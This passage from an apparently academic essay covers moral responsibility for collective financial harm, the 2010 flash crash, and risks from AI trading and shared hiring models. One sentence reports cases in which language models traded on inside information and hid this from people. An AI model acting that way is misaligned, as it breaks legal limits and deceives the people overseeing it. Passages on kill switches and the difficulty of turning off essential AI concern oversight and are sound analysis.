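The same method works for a larger, invented case. There are 1,000 agents, and 1,000,000 units of harm occur if at least 600 of them act, but none if fewer do. One agent's act is decisive only if exactly 599 of the other 999 act. Suppose she has no idea how many will, and treats every number from 0 to 999 as equally likely. Her chance of being decisive is 1 in 1,000, and the expected cost of her act is

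1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units

By Kagan's reasoning, she should refrain unless acting does at least that much good. But if she knows that 900 others will act, the harm will occur whatever she does, so her act adds no harm.

If the group is reduced to six agents and the threshold to three, an agent is decisive when exactly two of the other five act. The number of others who act can be anything from 0 to 5, so if these six numbers are equally likely, her chance of being decisive is 1 in 6. For the same total harm, the expected harm of her act is about 167,000 units.

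These results depend on what the agent believes about the others. She may have some idea of how likely each is to act, instead of treating every total as equally likely. The table compares several beliefs. In the percentage rows, the others decide independently.

| What the agent believes about the others | Chance of being decisive: 1,000 agents, threshold 600 | Chance of being decisive: 6 agents, threshold 3 |
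|---|---|---|
| Every total is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6 |
| Each acts with a chance of 50% | Less than 1 in 10 billion | 31% |
| Each acts with a chance of 60% | About 1 in 39 | 23% |
| Each acts with a chance of 90% | Practically zero | 0.8% |
| All will certainly act | Zero | Zero |

If each of the others in the large group has a 50% chance of acting, about 500 of them will act, and the total will almost never reach 599. At 60%, the likely total is right at the threshold, and the expected harm from one act rises to about 26,000 units. A modest change in what the agent believes about the others can therefore make a negligible act serious. In the small group, the chance that one act brings the total to the threshold stays substantial unless the agent is nearly sure what the others will do.

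The size of each contribution also matters. If one agent in the large group counts for as much as 50 ordinary ones, she is decisive whenever the others' total is between 550 and 599. If every total from 0 to 999 is equally likely, her chance of being decisive is 1 in 20, compared with an ordinary agent's 1 in 1,000.

For AI, this gives a few large developers a much stronger reason for restraint than it gives many small deployers. One of six developers can dismiss the chance of being decisive only if it is almost certain what the other five will do, and developers who say that stopping alone would change nothing are claiming that certainty. A deployer among thousands has a small chance of being decisive at best, and usually can't tell whether the total is near a threshold. It still shouldn't ignore a tiny chance of an enormous harm.

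Kagan's reply needs a threshold, and the torture machine does not obviously have one. In his version, the victim cannot tell whether 777 or 778 people have flipped their switches. If no single switch ever changes how he feels, flipping one has an expected harm of zero. Kagan denies that this could be true, because if the victim goes from no pain to agony, some step along the way must make a difference that matters. That inference is doubtful. Ghotbi notes that Parfit's case raises the ancient paradox of the heap, in which no single straw seems to turn a few straws into a heap. Kagan's reply fits financial crises better, because they contain many real thresholds. For example, one more bad loan may leave a bank unable to meet a payment on the day it falls due.

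### Helping and taking part

The philosopher Julia Nefsky rejects an assumption shared by Sinnott-Armstrong and Kagan, that an act can help bring about an outcome only by making a difference to it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, discusses a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton and thinks of her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory. If someone points out that one vote will almost certainly not decide the election, she is likely to give other reasons for voting, such as her duty as a citizen. Nefsky thinks the voter was right at first, in that her vote can help to elect Clinton without being decisive.

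On this account, an act helps to bring about an outcome if it could be among the causes and is not superfluous. It is not superfluous as long as the outcome might still not occur, at least partly because too few people act in that way. The same applies to harm, so while it is still open whether enough banks will lend recklessly to cause a crisis, each reckless loan helps to cause it, and nobody has to identify the loan that triggered it. The same is true of each button press on the torture machine, since the victim's agony might still not occur if too few people press their buttons.

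Once the harm is certain, Nefsky's account gives no more reason than Kagan's against contributing to it. If 900 agents are sure to act and 600 are enough to cause the harm, another act is superfluous. Where the account does give a reason, it is hard to say how much weight that reason has. An expected cost of 1,000 units can be compared with the profit on a loan, but "helping" has no obvious size. Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, objects that the account gives bad results in some cases, which may mean that we never have a reason merely to help. He adds that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it cannot be the one Nefsky identifies.

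In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks sets a stricter condition for obligation. People must contribute to a good outcome only if they have a good enough prospect of achieving it together and can raise its probability by an appropriate amount. In 2005, AIG could probably have met this condition if it had joined a campaign to regulate swaps. A mortgage broker in Ohio could have done little for such a campaign, so on this view the broker would have had no obligation to join.

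Kutz avoids the question of effects by basing responsibility on the intention to take part in a joint undertaking. His reply handles the case that defeats Kagan and Nefsky, because a torturer who joins 900 others is still taking part in torture even if 600 would have sufficed. But it does not apply to Credit Bank, which has no joint undertaking with its rivals, and they would probably be glad if it stopped lending. Nefsky raises a further problem for replies that, like Kutz's, do not depend on what an act can do. The contribution seemed wrong in the first place because the victims suffered, so a reason unrelated to their suffering seems to miss the point.

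### Virtue, total benefit and individual complaints

Endörfer next assumes that individual acts do contribute to a crisis and asks which moral theory explains why those contributions are wrong. Many philosophers who wrote about the 2008 crisis blamed bankers' greed or incompetence. They were relying on virtue ethics, which holds that an act is wrong if a person of good character would not do it.

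Endörfer's counterexample is a reformed Credit Bank. Ethics advisers have rid it of greed and incompetence, and after careful thought it makes the same loan to GTA, with the same effect on everyone else. A second, greedy Credit Bank fails to make the loan, perhaps because its staff bungle the paperwork. The virtuous bank has added to the risk and the greedy one has not, so character is a poor guide to who imposes risk. A virtue ethicist might answer that a truly virtuous bank would have refused the loan. Endörfer then asks why. If the reason is that the loan endangers other people, then that danger explains why the loan is wrong, and appealing to virtue adds nothing to the explanation.

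This fits Endörfer's wider view of crises. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), he argues that they result from "business as usual" in financial markets and cannot be blamed on a few wrongdoers. If he is right, better people in the same jobs would not be enough to prevent the next crisis.

Consequentialists can condemn the virtuous bank's loan, but Endörfer objects that they care only about totals. Suppose reckless lending pushes half a million people into extreme poverty and gives four billion others an extra $1 of purchasing power a month. If these small gains together slightly outweigh the suffering, a consequentialist must approve of the lending. The gains come to $4 billion a month, or $8,000 for each victim, so the winners could easily compensate the losers. A consequentialist would presumably welcome this transfer, since money does more good for the very poor. But if Credit Bank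 can only choose whether to lend, a consequentialist has to tell it to lend, even if no one ever compensates the victims.

Endörfer therefore turns to the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object only on their own behalf, so four billion small benefits do not add up to one large objection. A person also cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else more. Endörfer imagines Bert, whom the lending would ruin, and Ernie, who would gain a dollar a month. Bert has far more to lose, so his objection outweighs Ernie's, and it would do so even if four billion people were in Ernie's position.

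Uncertainty complicates this. Suppose that without the loan GTA's employees will lose three months' wages, and that if a crisis occurs each resident of the country has a one-in-a-million chance of falling into poverty. *Ex ante* contractualists discount a burden by its probability. Each resident's burden is then very small, so the employees have the stronger complaint and the bank should lend. *Ex post* contractualists count the full burden on whoever will eventually suffer it. In a country of 60 million people, a crisis would push about 60 into poverty, and each of them would have a stronger complaint than an employee who loses three months' wages. Endörfer takes the *ex post* view because, like Scanlon, he thinks a harm is just as bad when it strikes its victim by chance.

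The *ex post* view can forbid too much. If planes fly long enough, one will eventually crash into a house and kill someone, and the full burden of that death outweighs any passenger's holiday. Endörfer acknowledges that the view has critics and refers readers to others for replies. He stops short of a ban, concluding that banks should reduce the risk where they can and that society should offset the rest with benefits for those most exposed, such as affordable credit and good welfare programmes. The argument also has a gap. Bert's complaint is against what Credit Bank and many others do together. A complaint against Credit Bank alone still needs a further argument, such as Kagan's or Nefsky's, to connect the bank's own loan to Bert's ruin.

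### Injustice without blame

That gap is less troublesome for the American philosopher Aaron James, who locates the wrong in the practice as a whole. He starts from two intuitions about systemic risk: exposing people to it can be unjust even if no harm follows, and there may be nobody in particular to blame. He explains both by a responsibility he calls Collective Due Care. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017) summarises the idea this way: people often have good reason to engage in the activities that together produce systemic risk, and therefore share a responsibility to regulate the risk and distribute it fairly. James requires them to take whatever precautions are reasonably available, so that each person who bears the risk can expect to gain more than they lose.

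People in a fishing town where nobody works in finance and the banks refuse to lend would gain almost nothing from easy credit elsewhere, but they would lose their customers in a crash. By James's standard, they have a justified grievance even in a year when the banks are healthy, and they can press it without proving that any banker did wrong. James has applied the same principle to international trade and the unemployment it can cause. Barry (2020) criticises this use in *The regulation of harm in international trade*. The main practical difficulty is to say who must take the precautions. The people who benefit from credit are too large a group to act together, so the duty will in practice fall on governments.

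In a 2016 paper on what he calls faultless responsibility, the philosopher Luciano Floridi assigns the duty to the participants themselves. He considers good or bad outcomes that arise from many morally neutral interactions. By default, he holds every agent who helped cause the outcome fully responsible, whatever they intended, though particular circumstances can override this. One of his models is strict liability, the legal rule under which a firm pays for certain kinds of damage even if it took every precaution. If everyone in the network knows the rule beforehand, each has a reason to watch what the network as a whole is doing.

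In the Land Loan case, this rule would make Credit Bank and GTA each fully responsible at the outset, without dividing responsibility for the crisis between them. The rule is clearly attractive where contributors could monitor the system and change it, but it is harsh on people who could do neither. A first-time home buyer in 2006 had no way to monitor the mortgage bond market, and nothing she did differently would have steadied it.

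### Personal duties and fair institutions

Linarelli separates the question of what each person owes from the question of how a society should share the risk. For individuals, he starts with a rule against contributing to harm. Because that rule alone would be too demanding, he adds that refraining must not place a disproportionate burden on the contributor. He also requires that she knew or should have known of the harm, or that she fell short of some accepted standard through a trait such as greed.

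Linarelli's verdicts depend on a person's place in the market. A home buyer with a subprime loan is often innocent, because she could not have known how her mortgage would combine with others and may have needed the house to get her children into a decent school. Lenders and the institutions that turned bad mortgages into bonds are usually responsible, because they understood the risk and their shareholders could have invested elsewhere. An estate agent is a harder case. She expects the bubble to burst, but she is her family's only earner, and her firm will fire her if she sends clients to a more careful broker. Linarelli doubts that anyone can ask her to give up her work unless society offers her an alternative.

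Linarelli thinks personal duties are not enough, and the estate agent example shows why. Even a conscientious buyer cannot tell whether her risky mortgage would be harmless or one too many. He draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued that the community has the primary obligation to ensure that enough people refrain. Individuals then have duties because the community has made rules. In the earlier calculation, a regulator who can count the 1,000 agents could license 500 of them to act, and no agent would have to guess what the others were doing.

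Linarelli uses luck egalitarianism to decide who should carry the remaining risk. On this view, people should be relieved of bad luck they did not choose but held to the results of gambles they did. He applies Ronald Dworkin's idea of hypothetical insurance, which involves working out what cover people would have bought from a position of equality. Schuppert objects that insurance turns a collective risk into an individual one and comes close to blaming the victim, as if a pensioner should have known that his fund held overrated derivatives. The objection would be decisive if the pensioner really had to buy a policy, but it is weaker here because the policy is imaginary, and a government could use it to work out how much publicly funded protection to give him.

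### Too little risk

Governments could stop most reckless lending by stopping most lending, but Maffettone and Muldoon (2020) argue in *On the Normative Relevance of Systemic Risk* that societies can have too little systemic risk as well as too much. They use the term more broadly than financial regulators do, to mean any risk that people face because of how their society is organised and cannot easily avoid, such as the chance of a recession in the year they leave school. They contrast this with option risk, which people choose for themselves, for example by training as an actor instead of an accountant.

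When systemic risk is very high, people cannot plan and firms will not invest. The paper predicts stagnation when risk is very low, because new firms and ideas can't displace old ones, and people lose self-respect as society makes more of their choices for them. It compares systemic risk to a medicine that is useless in too small a dose and poisonous in too large a one. This position is called "interval limitarianism" in the paper because it sets both a lower and an upper limit on risk.

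The case for the upper limit is stronger. A country that guarantees health care removes a large systemic risk, and its citizens do not seem less free or enterprising as a result. They may be more willing to leave a safe job and start a business. The concern about freedom and enterprise has more force against a ban on all risky credit, which would shut out the poor buyers Linarelli wants to protect.

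How much financial risk is acceptable also depends on who takes it on. Maffettone and Muldoon give the example of payday loans, small short-term loans at very high interest, which can trap a poor family in debt but are useful to a house trader who resells quickly at a profit. They would judge the level of systemic risk from the position of the least well off, who stand to lose most from it over a whole life. By that test, a lending boom is not acceptable merely because it makes the average person richer.

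## Trading algorithms and the flash crash of 2010

A bank considering a risky loan has weeks to find out what other banks are doing, but a trading algorithm, a computer program that decides when to place and cancel orders, may have less than a second. On 6 May 2010, such programs took part in a crash in which US stock markets plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Most of these programs followed rules that people had written, whereas newer ones can work out their own strategies from data. The crash is still useful for studying AI because researchers later obtained a record of every trade in the market where it began.

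### The afternoon of 6 May

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors who own many US shares often sell E-minis as a hedge, because they gain on the contracts if share prices fall. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a September report by the staffs of the CFTC, which supervises US futures markets, and the SEC, which supervises US stock markets.

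Traders were already nervous that day about the debt crisis in Greece, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Mother Jones (2010) identified the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm could have sold the contracts as a block, given the job to a broker or managed the sale itself. It chose an algorithm with a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

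If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, this algorithm would try to sell 4,500 in the next. Heavy trading normally means there are plenty of buyers, but trading also picks up when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth among themselves. The algorithm would then sell faster even though no new buyer had appeared.

High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. These firms use very fast programs to buy and sell, and they rarely hold much for long. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought E-minis, which had become cheap, while selling shares or funds that track the same index. This spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

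By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price of the E-mini had dropped by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares went on falling. Private investors often leave a stop-loss order with their broker, which is an instruction to sell if a share drops to a certain price. The falling market set off many of these orders when hardly anyone was buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. By 3:08 the E-mini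 was nearly back to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too. The exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices.

An investor whose shares sold at 40% below their earlier price got no such relief. He lost money partly because of a hedge by a company he may never have heard of. This is a mild example of originator-victim asymmetry, since the company also got worse prices for the contracts it sold. Prices recovered the same afternoon, so the crash had little chance to affect jobs or credit, and it shows how trouble spreads within a market much better than how it reaches people outside.

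### What the high-frequency traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini trades from 6 May and the three days before, using records that identified the account on each side of every trade. They identified accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up a large position, and divided them into market makers and high-frequency traders, which traded far more.

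The two groups together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts. The mutual fund company was selling more than twelve times as many, so the groups could pass its contracts on but could not keep them. Both groups bought as the price fell rather than simply leaving the market.

The high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. They tended to buy in the same seconds that the price rose and sell in the same seconds that it fell. Market makers normally did the opposite, which helps to steady prices, but during the crash their trading no longer followed its usual relation to price changes.

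High-frequency traders also had an advantage over everyone else on ordinary days. When they were net buyers in one second, the price rose in the next and stayed higher for another 20 seconds. This fits a theory that the fastest programs react to news first and buy from slower traders who have not yet updated their prices. The slower traders lose on such deals, so they have a reason to offer fewer contracts.

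Earlier versions of the research said more about whether high-frequency traders were to blame. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash, but that their responses to the selling made it worse. The 2014 version concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash by insisting on trading immediately, ahead of others. The published paper has a narrower main finding, that their pattern of trading did not change during the crash. The regulators used an early version of the research for their own account of the E-mini, which partly explains why the two accounts agree.

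### One large sale and many reactions

CME, the company that runs the E-mini market, objected to the focus on a single seller. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9% of trading while the algorithm was running. These percentages make the sale look smaller than it was, because fast traders bought many of the other contracts and resold them moments later. The mutual fund company was not going to buy its contracts back, and its sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

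But the size of the sale cannot explain the crash by itself. The algorithm finished within about 20 minutes, so it must have sold most of the last 40,000 contracts after the price had begun to recover. The same firm had also sold 75,000 contracts on an earlier occasion, but over more than five hours, using both manual trading and algorithms that took account of the price.

Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, was also breaking the law that afternoon. He used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, pushes the price down by making it seem that many people want to sell. US authorities charged Sarao in 2015 and alleged that he had added to the imbalance between sellers and buyers on 6 May. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. His orders may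 well have made buyers more cautious, but he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash.

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". No one can rerun the afternoon without the large sale or without Sarao, so no one can know how much of the damage either caused. The most likely explanation is that the sale started the fall and other traders' programs made it so deep by reacting.

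This makes the flash crash only partly a case of unstructured collective harm. The traders had no common plan, but one of them stands out far more than any single bank does in a lending boom. That seller could have seen the danger of selling at any price in a volatile market, even though it could not have known how thousands of other programs would respond.

### Svetlova's argument about AI

Svetlova argues that AI ethics has concentrated too much on individual programs, asking whether they are biased, whether anyone can explain their decisions and whether they protect privacy. A program can do well on all three and still add to systemic risk, because the risk builds up from the way programs respond to one another, even when nobody misuses them and none malfunctions. Apart from Sarao's fraud, the flash crash fits this description. The selling algorithm followed its instructions, and the high-frequency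 programs traded as they normally did.

Programs that learn could make such events more likely in several ways. Firms may buy models and data from the same few suppliers, or copy a successful competitor, and then all sell at once. Programs may learn to collude without being designed to. People may stop trading when they no longer understand the market, and programs may then treat the lack of buyers as a negative signal and sell at even lower prices. Svetlova takes these possibilities from financial authorities and other researchers and treats them as hypotheses that need testing against data.

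Svetlova's most recent example is 16 March 2020, when the main stock indices fell by 12–13%. The MIT economist Andrew Lo attributed the fall to AI models that lost money at the same time. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since a pandemic was closing much of the world economy and, as she notes, advanced AI accounted for only a small part of trading.

Svetlova argues that AI weakens all three of the usual grounds for responsibility: intention, knowledge and control. A programmer may give a system the goal of making a profit, but the system finds the strategy. The programmer may be unable to explain why the system sold a particular share, let alone predict how it will interact with other systems. Feedback between systems also makes their combined effect hard for any one firm to control. She also sees a problem of motivation, because the more technology there is between traders and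 the people they affect, the less the traders think about those people.

Svetlova therefore wants ethicists to assess the relations between systems as well as the systems themselves. Suppose two funds own the same share, and one has a rule to sell if the price falls by 5% and the other if it falls by 7%. A sale by the first fund can push the price low enough to set off a sale by the second. Someone who inspected either rule alone would find nothing wrong with it, because the danger comes from the combination. She draws on the "ethics of complexity", which starts from the premise that nobody inside a complex system can fully know how it works.

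If no firm can know enough, firms alone cannot bear a duty to know. Svetlova would give this duty to an intermediary, such as a professional association or an industry-wide research centre. The intermediary would find out which programs copy each other or herd, and collect knowledge about how they interact. It would also record what nobody can find out, and use this to decide how much a single firm can reasonably be expected to know. It would consult traders, engineers and the public, and hold firms to account on behalf of outsiders who cannot do so themselves.

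### What an intermediary could do that a regulator cannot

Regulators already have some of these tasks. Svetlova objects that regulators place duties on individual firms, which must limit order sizes, test their algorithms and report on their own risks. In her view, this treats a problem of the whole system as a fault in individual firms. She thinks the law can hardly avoid this, because it has to tell particular firms what to do.

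The objection applies to many trading rules but not to all financial regulation. The European Systemic Risk Board, for example, exists to monitor the system as a whole. Regulators also have much better information. CME does not publish the identities of traders, but it gives the CFTC records that show which account made each trade. An association without legal powers would have to ask firms for such records, and the firms would be reluctant to reveal their strategies. Even with legal powers, the US regulators needed almost five months to explain half an hour of trading, and almost five years to charge Sarao.

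An intermediary would be more useful for collecting information that firms hide from regulators. A firm whose program nearly caused a crash has little reason to tell an authority that can fine it, but it might tell a body without that power. American pilots, for example, can report their mistakes to NASA, which does not punish them. Svetlova points to aerospace as an industry that tries to learn from accidents instead of shifting blame. An intermediary could also compare markets in different countries, while most regulators have powers only in their own.

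A regulator could also set up a confidential reporting channel, so the advantage of a professional association is that it would separate the people who collect reports from those who impose penalties. But trading firms would probably fund the association, which would make it poorly suited to represent a Spanish farmer. Firms might also use its existence as an excuse to stop asking questions themselves. The seller on 6 May could have chosen a safer algorithm without industry-wide research, so firms should still have to find out what they can about their own programs.

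### Models of AI trading

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, summarise a report they wrote for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers in December 2025. They name five features of AI that could make existing risks in finance worse:

- Concentration and entry barriers: a few companies supply the models, and the cost of building new ones keeps competitors out, so financial firms depend on the same suppliers and cannot easily switch.
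- Model uniformity: firms whose models have the same foundations are likely to react in the same way to a shock.
- Monitoring challenges: supervisors cannot easily see what complex models are doing or which firms depend on each other.
- Overreliance and excessive trust: users may follow a model blindly, then all abandon it when it makes a mistake.
- Speed: firms react faster to bad news, which leaves less time to stop a process that has gone wrong.

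The list is the advisers' judgement about what could happen, and they do not measure how large any of these effects is. The flash crash clearly supports the parts of the list about speed and poor monitoring. It is much weaker evidence for the part about uniformity, because the programs involved had different strategies and reacted to each other.

Cecchetti and colleagues also mention cases in which language models traded on inside information and hid this from people. These cases resemble Sarao's fraud more than herding, and they don't show how a large number of such models would behave together in one market.

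Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, use a mathematical model to study uniformity. Each investor who uses AI receives an estimate x of what an asset is worth:

x = v + ρη + √(1 − ρ²) ν

The true value is v. All AI investors share the error η, and each also has its own error ν. The number ρ determines how much of their error they share, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Averaging many estimates tends to cancel out their separate errors but not an error they share. Suppose both errors are typically about $1 and ρ is 0.6, Meng and Chen's estimate. The average of 100 independent estimates would typically be wrong by about 10 cents. The average of 100 AI estimates would be wrong by about 61 cents, and adding more investors could not bring this below 60 cents.

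In this model, shared errors make prices swing more but do not by themselves make a fall feed on itself. That also requires feedback from the price to the asset. A company may have to pay more for loans because its share price has fallen, for example, and AI models that learn from the new prices then become more pessimistic. If each fall leads to another that is r times as large, the total fall is the first one multiplied by

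1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. They also claim that r grows faster and faster as more investors use AI, because AI trading makes the market thinner. This claim is questionable because it depends on a fall in their figure for how far an order moves the price, and a market in which orders move the price less is normally deeper, not thinner.

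The paper contains observations as well as results from the model, and they deserve different degrees of trust.

| Result in Meng and Chen | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The average similarity of large US investment managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, on a scale where 1 means identical | Official records of holdings |
| The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52% | Official records of holdings |
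| Shared signals and feedback make extreme losses 18–54% larger | The model, with estimated values |
| The largest fall in price grows from 14% to 40% as AI use and shared error increase | A simulation with 500 institutional investors |
| Japanese shares fell 8.5% within 15 minutes in August 2024 | The model, not market data |

The records show that portfolios became slightly more alike, but they don't establish that AI was the reason. Index funds and the popularity of a few very large companies could also have made portfolios more alike. Meng and Chen try to rule out such explanations, and describe their evidence that AI was the cause as suggestive. The records are also quarterly, so they cannot show whether AI programs sell together in the minutes of a crash.

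*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) considers AI agents, which act as well as give advice. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names. An invented example illustrates their main result. Suppose each of 1,000 agents independently has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. About ten will fail, and it is practically impossible for half of them to fail at once. Now suppose they all run on the same underlying model, which has a 0.1% chance of a fault that makes every agent fail. The chance that they all fail together is then at least 0.1%, however many agents there are. The same would be true of employers who screen applicants with one model.

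Nagaraj and Lee add that using different models does not completely remove the danger. If agents rely more heavily on one another in a crisis, they can all make the same move even if they share no model. This is closer to what happened in 2010. The numbers in the monograph are all illustrative, and estimating the real ones remains an open problem.

### Trading halts, kill switches and algorithm tags

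The exchange's system triggered the five-second pause on 6 May automatically. It pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would otherwise move the price of the E-mini by more than six index points, about half a percent at the time. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets a new price and normal trading resumes. The pause gives buyers time to notice that the price is low and stops one forced sale from immediately setting off the next.

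The E-mini's quick recovery suggests that the pause helped, although buyers might have returned without it. Any benefit was also limited to that market. Arbitrageurs had already spread the selling to shares, many of which kept falling after the E-mini steadied. Cecchetti and colleagues think that authorities may need to apply halts more widely and more often as AI spreads, perhaps with the help of AI tools.

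Halts can also make a fall worse, because traders who expect one may hurry to sell before it begins. Svetlova warns that a market can become unstable if most participants withdraw at the same time, even if each does so for safety. In Meng and Chen's simulation, rules that slow trading create a similar problem. Fast AI traders withdraw, slower traders cannot replace them, and the largest losses grow. Meng and Chen suggest testing this result by comparing countries with different rules.

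Nagaraj and Lee argue that no control applied while agents are running can reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster. This follows largely from their assumption that no check can catch the irreversible act in time. Halts can still be useful in stock markets, where prices can recover and exchanges can cancel trades, as they did in 2010.

A kill switch lets a firm turn off its own trading program, which is clearly useful when a single program goes wrong. In August 2012, a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because the firm could not stop it quickly enough.

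The danger arises when many firms use their switches at the same time. If ten firms' programs each buy 100 contracts at every price step, they buy 1,000 per step in total, and a sale of 4,000 contracts lowers the price by four steps. If six of the firms have switched off, the other four buy only 400 per step, and the same sale lowers the price by ten steps. The larger fall may persuade the last four to switch off too. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned of this danger in a passage that Svetlova quotes, adding that firms may not want to switch their programs on again until the others do.

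Germany requires trading firms to attach a number to each order that identifies the algorithm behind it. After a crash, investigators can separate one program's orders from the firm's other orders, which should make it easier to reconstruct what happened. The tags have not solved the larger problem of understanding how trading algorithms interact. Svetlova quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's view in 2019 that researchers were "still far from having a robust understanding" of these interactions. Tags may also become less informative once programs learn, because the same number can stand for different behaviour from one month to the next. A tag that identifies only a firm's own algorithm also will not show whether many firms have built theirs on the same supplier's model.

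Switching off AI becomes harder as firms come to depend on it. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann report that some authorities expect to be able to turn off a misbehaving AI system, much as they suspend trading in a flash crash. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt this will work, because it may not be clear how the financial system would function once an essential AI is turned off. An exchange can close for five seconds and reopen with an auction, but a bank that has handed its payments and fraud checks to AI could stop the AI only if it still had staff or older software able to do the work.

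## Many employers using the same screening model

The programs in the flash crash did their damage by reacting to one another, but employers who screen job applicants with the same software can do harm without reacting to one another, because the software gives each of them the same answer. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) discusses this as a case of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to similar systems, such as those trained on the same data.

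Hiring is a good place to study the risks of many organizations using the same model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) cites figures that put the share of US employers using algorithms to screen or rank applicants at over 90%, and reports that many buy them from the same few vendors. In May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies were customers of one vendor, HireVue.

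### Ten employers and one model

Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of the qualified people who apply to them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. If the employers all use one model with one cut-off, anyone it misjudges for one job it misjudges for all ten. Three in ten qualified applicants then get nowhere.

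If ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of applicants, an applicant receives three wrong rejections on average, whether the employers' errors are independent or come from a shared model. When the errors are independent, almost everyone gets through somewhere. With a shared model, all ten employers wrongly reject the same 30% of applicants and none of the others. An auditor who checks one employer, however carefully, can't see the difference, because its error rate is 30% either way.

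The models do not have to be identical. Imagine that one qualified applicant in ten has had an unusual career, and that each employer's own model rejects such people 90% of the time. It rejects the others about 23% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 30%. All ten models reject

0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

or 3.5% of qualified applicants, almost 6,000 times as many as with independent errors. Yet the correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.19, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

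In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring how much systems' failures overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. In one experiment, they trained sets of models to predict several things about a person, such as whether they have a job or health insurance. Some sets were trained on the same people's records and others on separate records. Error rates were nearly identical, but the sets trained on the same people's records generally got every prediction wrong for more people. The overlap was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

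Sharing does not always have this effect. When the same researchers built image classifiers on a shared foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks), the classifiers failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch. A list of who uses which components is therefore a rough guide at best, and someone has to measure the errors directly. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) did so for commercial systems that process images, speech and text. In all eleven datasets, more people got a wrong result from every system than would be expected by chance.

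### How a better tool can leave every firm worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared screening tool may not find employers better staff, even if it is more accurate than any recruiter. Better staff might have been a reason for employers to put up with some unfairness.

In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can use its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of the other recruiter's, or a shared tool that gives both firms the same list. The result needs two conditions:

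- A fresh opinion is worth having. When two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list.
- A weaker rival is an advantage. The firm that chooses second does better if the other firm's list is less accurate, because the best candidate is then more likely to be left.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate tool that each firm will prefer whatever its rival does, even though both firms would do better if they kept their recruiters. When the firms share a list, the one that chooses second has to take the runner-up on that list rather than the top candidate on a new one.

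For example, suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. A recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the tool does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a firm's average gain is as follows:

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | $124,100 | $122,900 |
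| Firm uses the tool | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm gains by switching to the tool, whatever the other does, but when both switch, each is about 0.4% worse off than if neither had.

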